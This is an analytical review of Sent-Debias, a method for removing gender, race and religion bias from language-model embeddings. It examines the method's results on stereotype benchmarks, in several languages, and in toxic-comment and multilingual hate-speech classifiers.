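Liang and colleagues describe the losses as "1 - 3%", but BERT lost 3.6 points on SST-2. In a thousand sentences, that means about 109 mistakes instead of 73, or half as many again. "Preserves performance" is fair for QNLI and for ELMo on SST-2, and generous for the rest. (The paper does not name the measure for CoLA. It is probably the Matthews correlation, the usual one for that task, so 57.6 does not mean that BERT got 57.6% of the sentences right.)

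The researchers suggest a different reason for the loss on each task. CoLA depends on grammar, and removing gender information could create a mismatch between a pronoun and the rest of its sentence. In sentiment data, labels can correlate with gender, so a classifier without access to gender may lose a shortcut that raised its accuracy. If that happened on SST-2, some of the accuracy was lost by making the classifier fairer. But the subtraction may simply have removed useful information about sentiment. Telling these explanations apart would require checking which sentences the debiased classifier got wrong, and the paper reports only overall scores.

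Like May and colleagues, Liang and colleagues note that such tests cannot rule bias out, and they call for new measures. They add that their method does not remove all the bias that these tests measure, and that further fine-tuning can bring bias back from the new training data. They warn that using their models is "NOT in itself enough" and that each application needs its own investigation. They tested only English and treated gender as binary, though they acknowledge that it is not.

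None of their experiments compared a classifier's performance between demographic groups. They could have divided the SST-2 sentences into those that mention women and those that mention men, and compared the true positive rates before and after debiasing. Both rates might have fallen equally, or most of the extra mistakes might have been on sentences about one group. May and colleagues had warned in 2019 that biases found with SEAT may not carry over to applications, and suggested measuring bias in the applications instead.

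## Later tests on stereotype benchmarks, in English and other languages

SEAT compares embeddings with one another, while CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two benchmarks from 2020, check which words a language model predicts. Researchers have used these two benchmarks to test Sent-Debias on more models, on race as well as gender and religion, and in eight languages. They subtract the bias directions from the vectors in the model's last layer, just before the model turns those vectors into word predictions.

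### What a score of 50% means

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) collected 1,508 pairs of sentences from crowdworkers in the United States for the benchmark *CrowS-Pairs*. The sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify a group, as in "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions" in place of "trailer parks". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence the higher probability.

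StereoSet (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) tests a model with fill-in-the-blank sentences. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype.

The ideal score on both benchmarks is 50%. A model can reach it by having no preference in any item, or by strongly favouring the stereotype in half the items and the anti-stereotype in the other half. A model that picks words at random also scores 50%. StereoSet therefore includes a language modelling score, the percentage of items in which the model prefers a meaningful word to an unrelated one. An ideal model scores 100 on this measure, and a random one scores 50.

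Both benchmarks measure association bias but cannot measure equality of performance. Neither "soft" nor "determined" is the correct answer, so there are no errors to count for each group.

The scores also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. Nangia and colleagues hid the shared words one at a time and measured how well each fitted with "trailer parks" or "mansions". They avoided predicting the changed words from the shared ones because a word can score higher just for being common. Meade and colleagues did predict the changed words, citing doubts about the original method's calibration. The base version of BERT scored 71.4% on the religion pairs in the original paper and 62.9% in Meade and colleagues' tests. That difference is larger than most of the changes Sent-Debias produced.

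### The state of knowledge in 2022

The survey by Meade and colleagues, published at a conference in 2022, was to their knowledge the first large-scale comparison of debiasing methods for pretrained language models. It covered BERT, two of its variants (ALBERT and RoBERTa) and GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. They estimated the directions from 2.5% of English Wikipedia. These are the stereotype scores before and after Sent-Debias, in per cent:

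| Attribute and model | StereoSet, before | StereoSet, after | CrowS-Pairs, before | CrowS-Pairs, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, BERT | 60.3 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 52.3 |
| Gender, ALBERT | 59.9 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| Gender, RoBERTa | 66.3 | 62.8 | 60.2 | 52.1 |
| Gender, GPT-2 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 56.9 | 56.1 |
| Race, BERT | 57.0 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 62.7 |
| Race, ALBERT | 57.5 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
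| Race, RoBERTa | 61.7 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 65.1 |
| Race, GPT-2 | 58.9 | 56.4 | 59.7 | 55.4 |
| Religion, BERT | 59.7 | 58.7 | 62.9 | 63.8 |
| Religion, ALBERT | 60.3 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 25.7 |
| Religion, RoBERTa | 64.3 | 63.9 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| Religion, GPT-2 | 63.3 | 59.6 | 62.9 | 35.2 |

Sent-Debias moved seven of the eight gender scores towards 50%, but only three of the eight race scores and five of the eight religion scores. It also did little for race on SEAT, where BERT's average effect size fell only from 0.620 to 0.612. The word list may partly explain this. It includes "black, white, asian" and "africa, america, china", so some of the swapped sentences probably differ in colour or geography and have little to do with race.

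The religion scores on CrowS-Pairs vary widely because there are only 105 religion pairs. BERT's apparent increase in bias, from 62.9% to 63.8%, is a change in a single pair. ALBERT went from favouring the stereotype in 63 pairs to favouring it in 27, so the subtraction replaced a moderate preference with a stronger one in the opposite direction. RoBERTa also overshot, from 60% to 41%, but this counts as a slight improvement because 41% is a little closer to 50%. Meade and colleagues warn against drawing too many conclusions from these two benchmarks alone.

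They also checked whether the models had simply become worse at predicting words. Their main measure was perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. After gender debiasing, BERT's perplexity hardly changed (4.47 to 4.48), but GPT-2's more than doubled, from 30.2 to 65.5. GPT-2 also had the largest improvement in gender bias on StereoSet.

Random answers from a damaged model would explain only a small part of that improvement. GPT-2's language modelling score fell from 91.0 to 87.4, which is the drop we would expect if the subtraction had replaced about 9% of its answers with coin flips. That would lower the stereotype score by about one point, but the score fell by 6.6. Other damage might still have contributed, because a model can lose finer distinctions and still reject an unrelated word like "fish".

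Performance on ordinary tasks held up better than in 2020. GLUE is a collection of nine English tasks, including the three that Liang and colleagues used. After gender debiasing and fine-tuning, the average GLUE score went from 77.7 to 77.8 for BERT, 79.1 to 78.5 for ALBERT, 81.3 to 81.4 for RoBERTa and 73.0 to 72.6 for GPT-2. GPT-2's loss comes entirely from one task, WNLI. On SST-2, which uses film reviews, BERT lost 0.3 points, compared with 3.6 in the original paper.

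The order of the steps may explain the difference. Liang and colleagues debiased BERT after fine-tuning it. Meade and colleagues debiased before fine-tuning, and they suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn information the subtraction removed. If so, the model may also relearn gender information that helps it predict the labels. Most GLUE tasks, unlike the stereotype benchmarks, have correct answers, so researchers could in principle use them to compare error rates across groups, but the survey reports only overall scores.

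Meade and colleagues judged a different method, Self-Debias, the strongest of the five they tested. It prompts a model to write discriminatory text, then lowers the probability of the words that the prompt made more likely. This changes the text the model generates but not its embeddings, so it doesn't help a classifier that uses them.

### Testing the method across languages

A multilingual model processes many languages with the same network, so a gender direction estimated from English sentences might also help reduce bias in Dutch ones. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*. They estimated directions for mBERT from Wikipedia text in English, French, German or Dutch, then measured bias in all four languages, for 16 combinations. Sent-Debias reduced bias the most of the five methods tested, by an average of 13%.

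The 13% is a relative reduction in bias, measured as the distance from 50%. Averaged over the 16 combinations, that distance fell from 11.1 points to 9.6. The next-best method, further training with parts of the network randomly switched off, reduced it by 10%, about a third of a point less.

Averaged over the four sources of directions, the distance fell by 34% in German, 15% in Dutch and 10% in French, but rose by 17% in English. Directions from another language sometimes worked better than those from the same language. In French, German directions reduced the distance from 11.1 to 7.5, while French directions increased it to 12.2. Reusens and colleagues attribute many of the failures to overshooting, as when French directions moved the French gender score past 50%, from 50.8% to 46.7%.

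Most of the improvement was again in gender. With English directions, the Dutch gender score fell from 56.3% to 49.6%, while the race score fell only from 65.8% to 65.0% and the religion score from 80.8% to 79.2%.

All these scores come from small samples. The researchers knew of no peer-reviewed translations of CrowS-Pairs apart from the existing French version, so they translated three random samples of 40 pairs for each type of bias. They chose 40 because scores on samples of that size had a correlation of more than 75% with scores on the full dataset. The three religion samples must overlap, since they contain 120 pairs and the dataset has only 105 religion pairs.

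Even with a correlation of that size, the individual scores are imprecise. With 40 pairs in a sample, a single pair changes the score by 2.5 points, more than the average improvement of 1.5. Chance also inflates the distance from 50%, because scores above and below 50% both count as biased. A model choosing at random on 40 pairs would miss 50% by 6.3 points on average. English mBERT was 6.1 points from 50% before debiasing, so it had no clear bias to remove, and the increase afterward is weak evidence that debiasing made it more biased.

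The change in score after debiasing is more reliable than either score alone, because both scores use the same pairs. But the 16 combinations also share those pairs, so they are far from 16 independent tests.

Translation also causes problems because the stereotypes are American and the names in a sentence can considerably affect the result. One English pair compares Greg with Cynthia as "a successful marijuana entrepreneur". The Dutch version compares Julian with Fleur, and the German version omits the reference to marijuana.

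### Debiasing in a shared space

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, say that applying Sent-Debias directly to multilingual models has limited effect across languages. They cite as evidence the 2023 study by Reusens and colleagues, who had themselves called the results promising.

The researchers suspected that the languages were too far apart inside the model. In a plot of 100 sentences in four languages, the embeddings from Aya-expanse-8B, a multilingual text generator, formed a separate cluster for each language. To bring the languages together, the researchers used translated TED talks to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. One shared encoder compresses a sentence embedding to 128 numbers, and a separate decoder for each language reconstructs the embedding of the sentence or its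 translation. Sentences with the same meaning therefore end up close together in the compressed space. The researchers then applied Sent-Debias to the compressed embeddings and decoded the result.

They used the same samples of CrowS-Pairs as the 2023 study, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives the average distance from 50%, in points, with directions estimated from English:

| Tested in | mBERT, before | mBERT, after | Aya, before | Aya, after | Aya, after, in shared space |
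| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 6.1 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| French | 11.1 | 10.0 | 16.9 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 9.3 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 17.7 | 15.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

Applied directly, Sent-Debias reduced the average distance by 1.2 points for mBERT and 0.8 points for Aya, so the overall results are closer than the two papers' descriptions suggest. The results differ more outside English, where the average fell by 2.1 points for mBERT but only 0.2 for Aya. This supports Peng and colleagues' view that English bias directions transfer poorly in Aya.

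The models may differ in how closely they align their languages, but they were also scored differently. The score for mBERT depends on the probability of the words that differ, while the score for Aya depends on the probability of the whole sentence. The gap of 1.9 points is also smaller than the 2.5 points that a single pair is worth in each sample of 40. Peng and colleagues calculate that a score on 40 pairs must be more than 12.5 points from 50% to count as significant bias. By that standard, mBERT was significantly biased only in Dutch to begin with.

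Applying Sent-Debias in the shared space had a much larger effect, reducing Aya's average distance by 42%, from 14.7 to 8.5, but removing the bias direction may not explain the whole reduction. Compressing an embedding to 128 numbers and reconstructing it loses information by itself, and a model that predicts words less well tends to score closer to 50%. The published results do not include the comparison needed to separate these effects, a version of Aya that uses the autoencoder without Sent-Debias. Peng and colleagues found changes of at most 1.3 points on three GLUE tasks, but these tasks do not test how well the model predicts words.

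### Languages with less training data

In *Bias Beyond English*, Zhou and Lu (2025) machine-translated 1,042 items from CrowS-Pairs into Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian, the last two of which have relatively little training data. They tested XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, using bias directions estimated from English Wikipedia. They describe subtracting each example's own average before PCA, as Hard-Debias does. Sent-Debias reduced bias by 22% in English, 38% in Chinese, 24% in Russian, 34% in Thai and 23% in Indonesian. Further training on English text with swapped group words reduced it by 13% in English and at most 6% in the other languages.

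Because the sample is much larger, chance affects these results less than those from 40 pairs. They suggest that bias directions in XLM-RoBERTa overlap across quite different languages. After a 34% reduction, Thai still scores about 42 on the researchers' scale, higher than the 37 English scored without any debiasing.

These percentages are not comparable with the 13% for mBERT, because Zhou and Lu measure how far apart the two sentences' scores are, regardless of which is higher. Suppose debiasing changes a model's log-probability score from −20 to −20.5 for the stereotypical sentence and from −22 to −21.5 for the other. The difference halves, so their measure falls by 50%. The usual CrowS-Pairs result stays the same, because the model still gives the stereotypical sentence the higher score.

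A model that gave every word the same probability would have a perfect score of zero on this measure. Zhou and Lu acknowledge a similar problem with Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model without documented support for Thai. It scored 13 in Thai and 26 in Chinese, and they attribute the lower score to its poor performance in Thai. They did not report how well XLM-RoBERTa predicted words after Sent-Debias, so some of its improvement could also come from worse word prediction.

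## Toxic comment detection: group gaps after bias is removed from the language model

Researchers can compare a toxic comment classifier's errors between groups, which the stereotype benchmarks don't allow. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, compared these errors before and after applying Sent-Debias, which they spell "SentDebias" and credit to Liang and colleagues. They also tried changing the training data, which worked better than Sent-Debias.

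### Three sources of bias

Elsafoury and colleagues distinguish three sources of bias in a toxicity classifier. Representation bias is the stereotypes a language model picks up in pretraining, which they use Sent-Debias to remove. Selection bias arises when training comments about one group are toxic more often than those about another. Overamplification bias arises when training exaggerates small differences between groups, for instance because one group appears in many more comments than another, and so in more contexts.

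They measure selection bias as the difference between two groups' shares of toxic comments. This difference was largest for religion (7.7 percentage points) and smallest for gender (2.7). For overamplification, they compare the number of comments about each group. This measures an imbalance that training might exaggerate, but not the exaggeration itself.

The names above come from a 2024 revision of the paper. The 2023 version calls the first two sources "upstream" and "sample" bias, but the conclusions about Sent-Debias and the best remedy are the same in both versions.

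### The comments, the groups and the gaps

The data come from the Civil Comments platform. The researchers kept about 400,000 comments that human annotators had labeled with the group each comment was about. They used 40% of these to fine-tune the base versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, which reached AUC scores between 0.902 and 0.911.

They then compared comments about women with those about men, comments about Black and Asian people with those about White people, and comments about Jews and Muslims with those about Christians. They grouped each comment by the people it is about rather than by who wrote it, which should favour Sent-Debias.

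The three fairness measures are the gaps in false positive rate, true positive rate and AUC between the marginalized groups and the other group. Each is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show which group the classifier treats worse. For race and religion, the researchers first average the rates of the two marginalized groups, which can hide differences between individual groups. If a classifier caught 90% of toxic comments about Black people, 70% about Asian people and 80% about White people, the gap in true positive rate for race would be zero.

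The AUC gap can miss unequal treatment too, since each group's AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks comments about that group. Suppose it ranks every toxic comment above every harmless one within each group, but scores comments about Muslims slightly higher than comparable comments about Christians. The AUC gap is zero, but applying the same threshold to both groups could flag more harmless comments about Muslims.

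In the original test set, 27% of comments about Black people were toxic, compared with 20% for White people and 7% for Asian people. The researchers therefore swapped the group words so that each comment appeared in a version for every group, with the same label, producing 55,476 test comments. Using this test set with the same classifiers reduced BERT's TPR gap for gender from 11.1 points to 3.6 and raised RoBERTa's for religion from 3.0 to 16.0. Both changes are larger than any that Sent-Debias produced when applied to the pretrained models.

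Swapping the group named in a comment can make its label wrong, because some comments are toxic only when they name a particular group. Elsafoury (2024), in *On the Sources of Bias in NLP Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of changing "Muslims are terrorists" to "Christians are terrorists". The researchers argue that such cases are not a problem in these data because the most common nouns and adjectives are similar in toxic and harmless comments. Their own word lists give some reason to doubt this, because "terrorists" is among the ten most common words in toxic comments about Muslims but is not on the list for harmless comments about Muslims or on any other group's list.

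### Sent-Debias before fine-tuning

Following Meade and colleagues, the researchers subtracted the bias subspace for gender, race or religion from each pretrained model, then fine-tuned the model on the toxicity data. They evaluated each subtraction on the corresponding groups, so the gender results below come from models with the gender subspace removed. Gaps are in points, and the AUC gap is multiplied by 100.

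| Attribute and model | Overall AUC | FPR gap | TPR gap | AUC gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, ALBERT | 0.847 → 0.840 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 3.9 → 3.2 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| Gender, BERT | 0.830 → 0.841 | 0.8 → 1.1 | 3.6 → 4.9 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Gender, RoBERTa | 0.851 → 0.856 | 0.5 → 0.6 | 3.2 → 2.2 | 1.1 → 0.3 |
| Race, ALBERT | 0.847 → 0.838 | 0.8 → 0.3 | 0.2 → 0.3 | 1.9 → 1.3 |
| Race, BERT | 0.830 → 0.829 | 1.6 → 2.1 | 0.2 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 2.4 |
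| Race, RoBERTa | 0.851 → 0.854 | 0.3 → 1.7 | 1.1 → 0.9 | 2.1 → 2.1 |
| Religion, ALBERT | 0.847 → 0.837 | 1.0 → 1.9 | 10.9 → 9.4 | 2.0 → 1.6 |
| Religion, BERT | 0.830 → 0.833 | 0.8 → 1.5 | 6.3 → 8.4 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
| Religion, RoBERTa | 0.851 → 0.843 | 2.2 → 2.1 | 16.0 → 10.0 | 2.7 → 0.3 |

Of the 27 gaps, 13 narrowed, 11 widened and three stayed the same. (The paper's debiasing tables give BERT's original FPR gap for gender as 0.09, or 9 points, but an earlier table gives 0.008. The larger figure is almost certainly a misprint. Using it would change the count to 14 narrowed and 10 widened.) Overall AUC never changed by more than about a point.

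Whether the gap between groups narrowed depended on the measure. The AUC gap narrowed in six of the nine cases and widened in one, while the FPR gap widened in six and narrowed in two. The TPR gap narrowed in five and widened in four. For a platform that deletes whatever its classifier flags, the FPR gap would matter more than the AUC gap, because false positives are harmless comments that it would delete.

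The results also varied by model. Seven of BERT's nine gaps widened, but most of the gaps for ALBERT and RoBERTa narrowed or stayed the same. Removing religious bias narrowed all three of RoBERTa's gaps and widened all three of BERT's. Many of these changes involve few comments. Each gender version of the test set has roughly 9,800 comments, about 10% of them toxic, so a one-point change in TPR is about ten comments. Elsafoury reports that none of the differences were statistically significant.

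The same models also have stereotype test scores, so association bias can be compared directly with equality of performance. After gender debiasing, BERT's gender score on StereoSet went from 60.7% to 47.5%, much closer to the ideal of 50%, but its TPR gap between comments about women and men grew from 3.6 points to 4.9. RoBERTa's StereoSet score improved from 66.3% to 51.8%, and its TPR gap shrank by one point.

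The SEAT results raise a more basic doubt about the experiment. Every SEAT score was identical to three decimal places before and after debiasing, whereas Meade and colleagues, starting from the same BERT score for gender, lowered it by almost a third. Elsafoury points out this discrepancy but does not explain it. Subtracting a direction from the embeddings should change the cosines that SEAT compares at least slightly, so the subtraction was probably never applied to the embeddings in this test. If the encoders used for toxicity detection had the same fault, the table above would show only how much results vary between training runs.

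Both versions of the paper nevertheless argue that association bias and performance gaps are related, because higher CrowS-Pairs scores correlated with larger gaps. Each model's correlations are calculated from three points, one each for gender, race and religion. For BERT, two of the three correlations are negative. The 2023 version reports that higher SEAT scores correlated with smaller gaps and that StereoSet showed no consistent pattern.

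### Sent-Debias after fine-tuning

The researchers also applied Sent-Debias to the classifiers after fine-tuning, to try to reduce overamplification. The gaps almost disappeared. Of the 27, 23 narrowed, many of them to zero, and four widened. But overall AUC dropped to between 0.42 and 0.56, which is about as good as guessing. Most of the classifiers now flagged either far more comments or far fewer, so their true and false positive rates were close to 0% or 100% for every group. Elsafoury and colleagues call the fairness results "misleading" and advise against using the method this way.

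They suggest the collapse happened because the subtraction removed information about toxicity along with the bias. This is possible, because fine-tuning tends to spread embeddings out along the direction that separates toxic from harmless comments. Swapping a word may then move an embedding mainly in that direction, and PCA would identify it as the bias direction. But Liang and colleagues also debiased BERT after fine-tuning, and its performance fell far less. A software fault, such as an untrained final layer, would also produce near-random scores, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

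### Balancing the training data

Elsafoury and colleagues report that the most effective remedy was to balance the training data by swapping group words, as they had done with the test data. A training comment about Black people then also appears in versions about White and Asian people, with the same label. This increased the training set from about 160,000 comments to 382,212.

They tried a second change to the data, adding artificial toxic comments until about half the comments about each group were toxic. The table below gives averages over the nine combinations of model and attribute, calculated from the individual scores, with gaps again in points.

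| Treatment | Overall AUC | FPR gap | TPR gap | AUC gap | Gaps narrowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.843 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 | |
| Sent-Debias before fine-tuning | 0.841 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 13 of 27 |
| Sent-Debias after fine-tuning | 0.498 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 23 of 27 |
| Added toxic comments | 0.825 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 18 of 27 |
| Swapped group words | 0.853 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 23 of 27 |
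| Both changes to the data | 0.813 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 23 of 27 |

Swapping group words narrowed as many gaps as the treatment that severely degraded the classifiers, but overall AUC rose slightly with swapping. Three gaps widened, all for race. RoBERTa's FPR gap rose from 0.3 to 1.8 points and its TPR gap from 1.1 to 3.8, and BERT's TPR gap rose from 0.2 to 1.9.

Combining both changes to the data produced even smaller gaps in the two error rates, but lowered AUC by three points. Adding Sent-Debias to this combination left the average FPR and AUC gaps about the same and raised the average TPR gap from 0.3 points to 0.8.

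Swapping group words in the training data changes what the classifier learns from the labels. Suppose the data contain 100 comments about Black people, 27 of them toxic, and 100 about Asian people, seven of them toxic. A classifier can then reduce its training errors by treating the word "Black" as a sign of toxicity. After swapping, each group has versions of the same 200 comments, of which 34 (17%) are toxic. The group word no longer helps predict the label, so relying on it no longer reduces training errors. Insults still predict toxicity, because swapping doesn't change them. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) criticizes other debiasing methods for reducing accuracy by removing the useful effects of words along with the misleading ones.

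Sent-Debias doesn't change the labels or the 27% and 7%. Even if it removes the group word's direction from the pretrained model, the model can learn other clues to the group during fine-tuning. For example, "police" is among the most common words in comments about Black people, but in the swapped data it appears equally often with every group.

The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. Elsafoury acknowledges in *Thesis Distillation* (2023), a summary of her doctoral research, that swapped training data may have done best because the test data were swapped in the same way. The larger training set may also have contributed to the higher AUC.

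Elsafoury and colleagues also measured SenseScore, the absolute value of the average change in a classifier's predicted probability when the group mentioned in a comment is swapped. Training on swapped data lowered BERT's score for race from 0.03 to 0.003. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in this average, so a low score does not mean that the classifier treats both comments in every pair the same. The researchers did not report SenseScore for Sent-Debias, although that method is meant to make embeddings insensitive to such swaps.

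Swapping also copies any mistakes in the labels. If an annotator wrongly marked a harmless comment about Black people as toxic, the White and Asian versions get the same wrong label, and the classifier may become equally wrong about all three groups. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that correcting biased labels worked better than debiasing a model trained on them. They looked at markers of African American English as well as swear words, slurs and mentions of identity.

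Another option is to make equal performance part of the training objective. *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025) presents a loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) designed to promote equal accuracy across groups. The paper reports improved fairness on two datasets and three types of neural network.

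## Hate speech in five languages: the SentBias results

Lin and colleagues tested Sent-Debias on tweets in five languages and grouped the tweets by who wrote them, whereas Elsafoury and colleagues grouped English comments by who they were about. In Lin and colleagues' tables, SentBias has the smallest average gaps in false positive rates for age, gender and country, but it classifies tweets no better than chance in every language except English. Several of the printed numbers are wrong, and one error leaves the study with no usable SentBias result for Polish.

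### The tweets and their authors

Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) assembled the tweets for *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech Recognition*. They inferred each user's age, gender, race and country, then checked the results on a crowdsourcing platform. Any remaining mistakes put users in the wrong group, which tends to make the measured gaps between groups smaller than the real ones.

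| Language | Authors | Tweets | Labelled as hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 64,067 | 83,077 | 37.0% |
| Italian | 3,810 | 5,671 | 19.5% |
| Polish | 86 | 10,919 | 8.9% |
| Portuguese | 600 | 1,852 | 20.5% |
| Spanish | 4,600 | 4,831 | 39.7% |

The Polish tweets come from 86 popular accounts, about 127 tweets from each. A gap between men and women in Polish may therefore reflect the habits of a few people.

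Lin and colleagues compare groups of tweet authors because they think the speaker affects whether a tweet is hateful. A racial slur, for example, can mean different things depending on the race of the person using it. They divided authors into two groups for each attribute: male and female, White and non-White, at or below the median age and above it, and living in the language's main country or elsewhere. They do not report the race or country gaps for Italian and Polish.

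The two baselines without debiasing both use mBERT. "Individual training" fine-tunes a separate classifier for each language, and "merged training" fine-tunes one classifier on all five. Two other methods, FGM and PGD, slightly alter the embeddings during training, which is supposed to stop the model from recognizing the author's group. The researchers' method pulls together the embeddings of tweets that have the same label but come from different languages or groups of authors. Unlike Sent-Debias, it uses the tweet authors' group labels during training. The researchers used one fixed random seed, so the tables don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

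### Four fairness scores

The monolingual equality difference (MED) compares false positive rates within one language:

MED = sum over groups of |group's false positive rate − overall false positive rate|

If the two groups together contain all the tweets, the overall rate lies between the two group rates, and the MED is simply the gap between them. In the invented example of younger and older authors, the updated classifier had false positive rates of 5% and 20%, and 12.5% overall. The MED is 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. (The published formula also adds up the languages, but the tables give each language separately and then an average.)

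MED ignores missed hate speech, unlike the TPR gap that *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) reports for mBERT on multilingual hate speech data.

The multilingual equality difference (MUED) is the same calculation on the pooled test tweets of all languages. It can differ a lot from the average MED because groups may be unevenly spread across languages. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless Spanish tweets and 5% of harmless English ones, whoever wrote them. The MED is then zero in both languages. But if women wrote 60 of 100 harmless Spanish tweets and 40 of 100 harmless English ones, and men wrote the rest, the pooled rates are 14% for women and 11% for men, so the MUED is 0.03.

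The multilingual equality performance difference (MEPD) treats the languages themselves as the groups:

MEPD = sum over languages of |language's macro F-score − average macro F-score|

A classifier that is equally bad in every language has a perfect MEPD of zero.

The fourth score, strategy destructiveness, is meant to measure side effects. If a method debiases for age, the score is the average increase in MED for the other attributes (gender, race and country). Attributes whose MED falls are supposed to count as zero.

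### Smaller gaps, much worse classification

These are the MED averaged over languages and the MUED, for merged training without debiasing and for SentBias:

| Attribute | Average MED, merged | Average MED, SentBias | MUED, merged | MUED, SentBias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.0645 | 0.0359 | 0.0306 | 0.0774 |
| Gender | 0.0645 | 0.0286 | 0.0126 | 0.0774 |
| Race | 0.0278 | 0.0300 | 0.0540 | 0.0286 |
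| Country | 0.0562 | 0.0266 | 0.0059 | 0.0343 |

The two measures give conflicting results for every attribute. By average MED, SentBias is fairer than merged training for age, gender and country, and slightly less fair for race. By MUED, it is fairer only for race.

The next table shows how well the classifiers detected hate speech, with merged training before each arrow and SentBias after it.

| Language | Accuracy | Macro F-score | AUC |
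| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 88.22 → 89.84 | 85.13 → 87.23 | 0.9247 → 0.8983 |
| Italian | 72.43 → 70.24 | 65.17 → 49.33 | 0.7224 → 0.4970 |
| Spanish | 71.85 → 60.22 | 71.58 → 39.42 | 0.8016 → 0.4872 |
| Polish | 87.48 → 58.25 | 64.40 → 37.57 | 0.7431 → 0.3512 |
| Portuguese | 61.40 → 58.95 | 54.79 → 40.73 | 0.5996 → 0.3860 |
| Average | 76.28 → 67.50 | 68.21 → 50.86 | 0.7583 → 0.5239 |

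SentBias has the highest English accuracy of any method in the study. Its AUC is about chance in Italian and Spanish, and well below chance in the other two languages. Accuracy does not reflect much of the damage. In Italian, it fell by only two points, while the macro F-score fell by 16.

Lin and colleagues conclude that SentBias "sacrifices too much model performance" and that its low MED is "false fairness". But in their overall comparison of the methods, they list the best MED and the lowest destructiveness among its strengths.

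### A classifier that hardly flags anything

The published scores are precise enough to work out how many tweets the classifiers flagged. All the Portuguese accuracies, for example, fit a test set of 285 tweets. SentBias has an accuracy of 58.95%, so it got 168 right and 117 wrong. If 5 of the 168 were hateful tweets and 163 were harmless ones, the F-scores are

hateful: 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 117) = 0.079

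harmless: 2 × 163 / (2 × 163 + 117) = 0.736

Their average is 0.407, which matches the printed macro F-score of 40.73. The tables also include an F-score that weights each class by its size. That score, 47.76, fits a test set with 112 hateful and 173 harmless tweets. The same calculation for Italian and Spanish gives these results:

| Language and classifier | Hateful tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged |
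| --- | --- | --- |
| Italian, merged | 116 of 238 | 117 of 629 |
| Italian, SentBias | 26 of 238 | 46 of 629 |
| Spanish, merged | 229 of 288 | 149 of 451 |
| Spanish, SentBias | 6 of 288 | 12 of 451 |
| Portuguese, merged | 33 of 112 | 31 of 173 |
| Portuguese, SentBias | 5 of 112 | 10 of 173 |

In Spanish, SentBias flagged 18 of 739 tweets and found 2% of the hate speech, while merged training found 80%. A program that never flagged anything would have been right 73% of the time in Italian and 61% in the other two languages, which is more often than SentBias was in all three.

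SentBias flags so few tweets that a large MED is almost impossible. If men and women each wrote half of the harmless Spanish tweets, and women wrote all 12 that SentBias wrongly flagged, the gap would still be only about 5 percentage points. The merged classifier wrongly flagged 149, so its gap in the same extreme case would be 66 points.

SentBias's AUC values near 0.5 in Italian and Spanish mean that it could not rank hateful tweets above harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would make the classifier flag more tweets, but it would not fix the ranking, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. In Portuguese, the AUC was 0.386. With 112 hateful and 173 harmless tweets, random scores would usually give an AUC within about 0.07 of 0.5, so the classifier apparently learned something that tends to rank harmless tweets above hateful ones. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.614, slightly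 better than merged training.

The Portuguese test tweets may be part of the problem. About 39% of them are hateful, compared with 20.5% in the whole corpus, so only about 17% of the tweets left for training and development can be hateful. That difference is too large to come from a random split. It makes Portuguese hard for every method, because a classifier trained where hate speech is rare will tend to flag too little of it where it is common.

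### The gaps, language by language

| Language | Age | Gender | Race | Country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.0583 → 0.1128 | 0.0583 → 0.0557 | 0.0562 → 0.0528 | 0.0431 → 0.0583 |
| Italian | 0.0554 → 0.0201 | 0.0554 → 0.0354 | | |
| Spanish | 0.0284 → 0.0063 | 0.0284 → 0.0102 | 0.0231 → 0.0165 | 0.0395 → 0.0011 |
| Polish | 0.0012 → 0.0201 | 0.0012 → 0.0208 | | |
| Portuguese | 0.1792 → 0.0204 | 0.1792 → 0.0208 | 0.0042 → 0.0208 | 0.0861 → 0.0204 |

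For age, the average improves only because of Portuguese. The average MED of the other four languages rises from 0.0358 to 0.0398. Portuguese has the smallest test set, with 173 harmless tweets, but counts as much in the average as English.

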